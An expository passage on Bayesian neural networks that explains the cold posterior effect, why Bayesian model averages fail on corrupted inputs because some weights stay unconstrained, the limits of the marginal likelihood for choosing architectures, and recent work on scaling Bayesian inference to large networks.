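Aitchison's explanation starts from how people build datasets. Suppose S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If a network gives a label probability p, the probability that all S people choose it is p^S. The correct likelihood for such a dataset is therefore the usual one raised to the power S, which has much the same effect as setting T to 1/S. For example, with two classes, three labellers and p = 0.8 for the first label, all three choose the first label with probability 0.512 and the second with probability 0.008. An image that enters the dataset therefore has the first label with probability 98.5%.

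Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on CIFAR10 or SVHN without data augmentation, although the creators of both datasets had curated them. They then simulated stricter curation by using copies of a trained network as the labellers. Curating only the training images didn't produce the effect, but curating the test images as well did. Curation can therefore cause the effect, but probably isn't the main reason for it on these datasets. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), Aitchison's own results also showed that curation explains only part of the effect.

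### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights for their ResNet from the prior and applied each network to the CIFAR10 training images. A typical network put nearly all the images into the same few classes. They took this as a sign of a poor prior, and changing the prior's variance didn't remove the cold posterior effect. But these predictions are weak evidence of a poor prior, because a training set with ten classes rules out the constant answers that random networks tend to give.

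A better test varies the amount of data. The energy U has one term for the prior and one for each training example, so the prior has more influence when there are few examples. Noci and colleagues sampled networks for random subsets of SVHN, from 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation. The full training set had shown no cold posterior effect, but the subsets did, and the effect was stronger for smaller subsets. Curation can't explain this, because a random subset is as curated as the full set.

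They also tried separating two overlapping clouds of points in a plane. The best boundary is a straight line, which a network with one hidden layer can represent. With 32 training points, however, the average at T = 1 had a more complicated boundary than the average at T = 0.01. In this small example, the Gaussian prior left too much posterior volume to complicated functions. As with the tanh networks with large weights, this can happen even if the prior favours each simple function over each complicated one. Noci and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the same is true of real problems.

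In fully connected networks, priors that make large weights more common weakened the effect and improved predictions, according to work by Fortuin and colleagues that Noci and colleagues cite. In convolutional networks, these priors could remove the effect but improved predictions less.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the cold posterior effect occurs only if the posterior underfits, whether it comes from a faulty prior, a faulty likelihood or another of these causes. This matches the earlier calculation for a bowl-shaped valley. At temperature T, each constrained direction adds about T/2 to the energy of a typical draw, so cooling to T = 0.1 cuts the excess from 0.12 per image to 0.012. The effect therefore shows that networks with higher loss can hold enough of the posterior to make even the averaged prediction worse, not that networks with very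 low training loss generalise badly.

### When the inputs change

The HMC average was the most accurate method on clean CIFAR10 test images. But on test images corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions, it was slightly less accurate than a single SGD network and six percentage points less accurate than the deep ensemble.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data leave unconstrained. Their simplest example is a pixel near the edge of MNIST images that is black, with value 0, in every training image. On the training data, the weight on this pixel is always multiplied by 0, so it doesn't affect the likelihood. If the weight is independent of the others under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior. A posterior sample therefore attaches random weights to all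 such pixels.

This does no harm as long as the pixels stay black. If noise sets 100 of them to 0.5, and their weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, each unit in the first layer receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.3 × √100 = 1.5. Standard training with weight decay avoids the problem because the decay shrinks these weights to zero.

Averaging doesn't cancel the errors from the random terms, because a ReLU unit replaces negative inputs with 0. A unit whose input should have been 0 therefore outputs about 0.6 on average. In a linear model the errors would cancel, because the random terms have mean zero.

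The same thing happens with any combination of inputs that never varies in the training data. If two pixels are always equal, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior distribution. The model with two weights and a single training input of (1, 1) behaved this way, which is why Guess and Check gave a random prediction for (1, −1). In a convolutional network, this applies to combinations that are constant across all the small patches the filters see.

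Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed the explanation on MNIST. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the sampled first-layer weights were spread out just as in the prior, while standard training had set them close to zero. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 least variable directions hurt the Bayesian average but not the standard network. Noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally.

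Bayesian averaging can lose a lot of accuracy on corrupted images. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR10 images, the Bayesian average scored 44% and standard training 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than five points better on clean images. On MNIST images with added brightness or fog, a Bayesian convolutional network with one choice of prior did no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. Shifting, rotating and scaling the digits did much less harm, probably because these changes mostly preserve the combinations that were constant in training.

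In the first HMC study, cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.001 closed the gap to SGD on noisy MNIST images. In the second, a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average over all the corruptions. A new prior worked better. It gives the first-layer weights a small variance along directions in which the training images hardly vary, so weights sampled along those directions stay small. The prior improved accuracy on most corruptions and made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles, but it didn't solve the problem completely.

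These results limit what posterior volume can explain. A good function has a large volume partly because many weights can change without affecting its answers on familiar inputs. Changing those same weights can alter the answers on unfamiliar inputs. A set of weight settings that all generalise well to new images from the training source may therefore contain hardly any that are accurate on noisy ones. SGD's advantage here doesn't come mainly from an implicit bias, because without weight decay it leaves the unconstrained weights at their initial values.

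The mechanism may also help explain why random fits do badly on tiny training sets. Sixteen MNIST images span at most 16 of the 784 input dimensions, so in a fully connected network the first-layer weights keep their prior distribution in at least 768 directions. Even uncorrupted new digits vary in some of those directions. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that Bayesian averages can do worse than standard training when data is very scarce.

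### What the marginal likelihood leaves out

The marginal likelihood Z looks like a natural way to choose between architectures, but it doesn't measure how well a network predicts after training. By the rules of probability, Z is a product with one factor for each training example:

Z = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁) · … · P(y_m | y₁, …, y_(m−1))

Each factor is the probability that the Bayesian model average gives to the next label after learning from the earlier ones. Z therefore includes predictions made after only one or ten examples, when the network has learned almost nothing. Accuracy after training depends only on the next factor, which is the probability given to a new label after learning from all the training examples.

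An architecture can have a higher Z than another and still generalise worse. Suppose every network in architecture A is 90% accurate. In architecture B, networks with 99% accuracy take up one part in 10^59 of the volume, and the rest guess between two labels. The two compare as follows, using average volumes as before.

| | Architecture A | Architecture B |
|---|---|---|
| Z after 1,000 examples | e^−105 | e^−146 |
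| Probability of the last 800 labels, given the first 200 | e^−84 | e^−8 |
| Accuracy of a random fit after 1,000 examples | 90% | 99% |

Z is about 4 × 10^17 times higher for A than for B, because B's poor predictions on the first examples greatly reduced its Z. The accurate networks make up most of B's posterior after about 200 examples, but B's Z doesn't overtake A's until there are about 1,425. Leaving out the factors for the first 200 examples gives the right ranking much sooner. The PAC-Bayes bound still holds for both architectures, but it is only an upper limit on the error, so a lower Z doesn't imply a higher error.

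Z can also differ between two models that make the same average predictions, as in Hanin and Zlokapa's linear networks of different depths. And two models with the same Z can behave very differently on new inputs. For example, if some pixels are black in every training image, the weights attached to them don't affect how well the network fits the training labels, so changing the prior over only those weights leaves Z unchanged. But that prior can determine whether the network still works on images where those pixels aren't black.

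### Larger networks

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended Bayesian methods to larger networks, but mostly by giving up exact sampling or a neutral prior. Thiagarajan and Zaki (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, kept full-batch HMC and made it faster. They first fitted a simple approximation to the posterior and found that many weights contribute little to the uncertainty of the predictions. Their networks had tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters, which is still small compared with modern image classifiers.

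Another approach moves a population of networks gradually from the prior to the posterior. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) combines this with gradients from small batches, because computing them from all the data is often infeasible. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (2026) also studies ways to use less data at each step, and notes that such methods can still need too much computation for large networks.

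*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies the largest networks, a ResNet with about 43 million parameters and a vision transformer with about 305 million. It fits a Gaussian with independent weights to the posterior instead of sampling from it. It centres the prior on the weights of a pretrained network, because training such large networks from scratch is very difficult. It therefore describes the posterior around a solution that pretraining had already found, and its results can't show how much volume such solutions take up under a prior that contains no information about the task.
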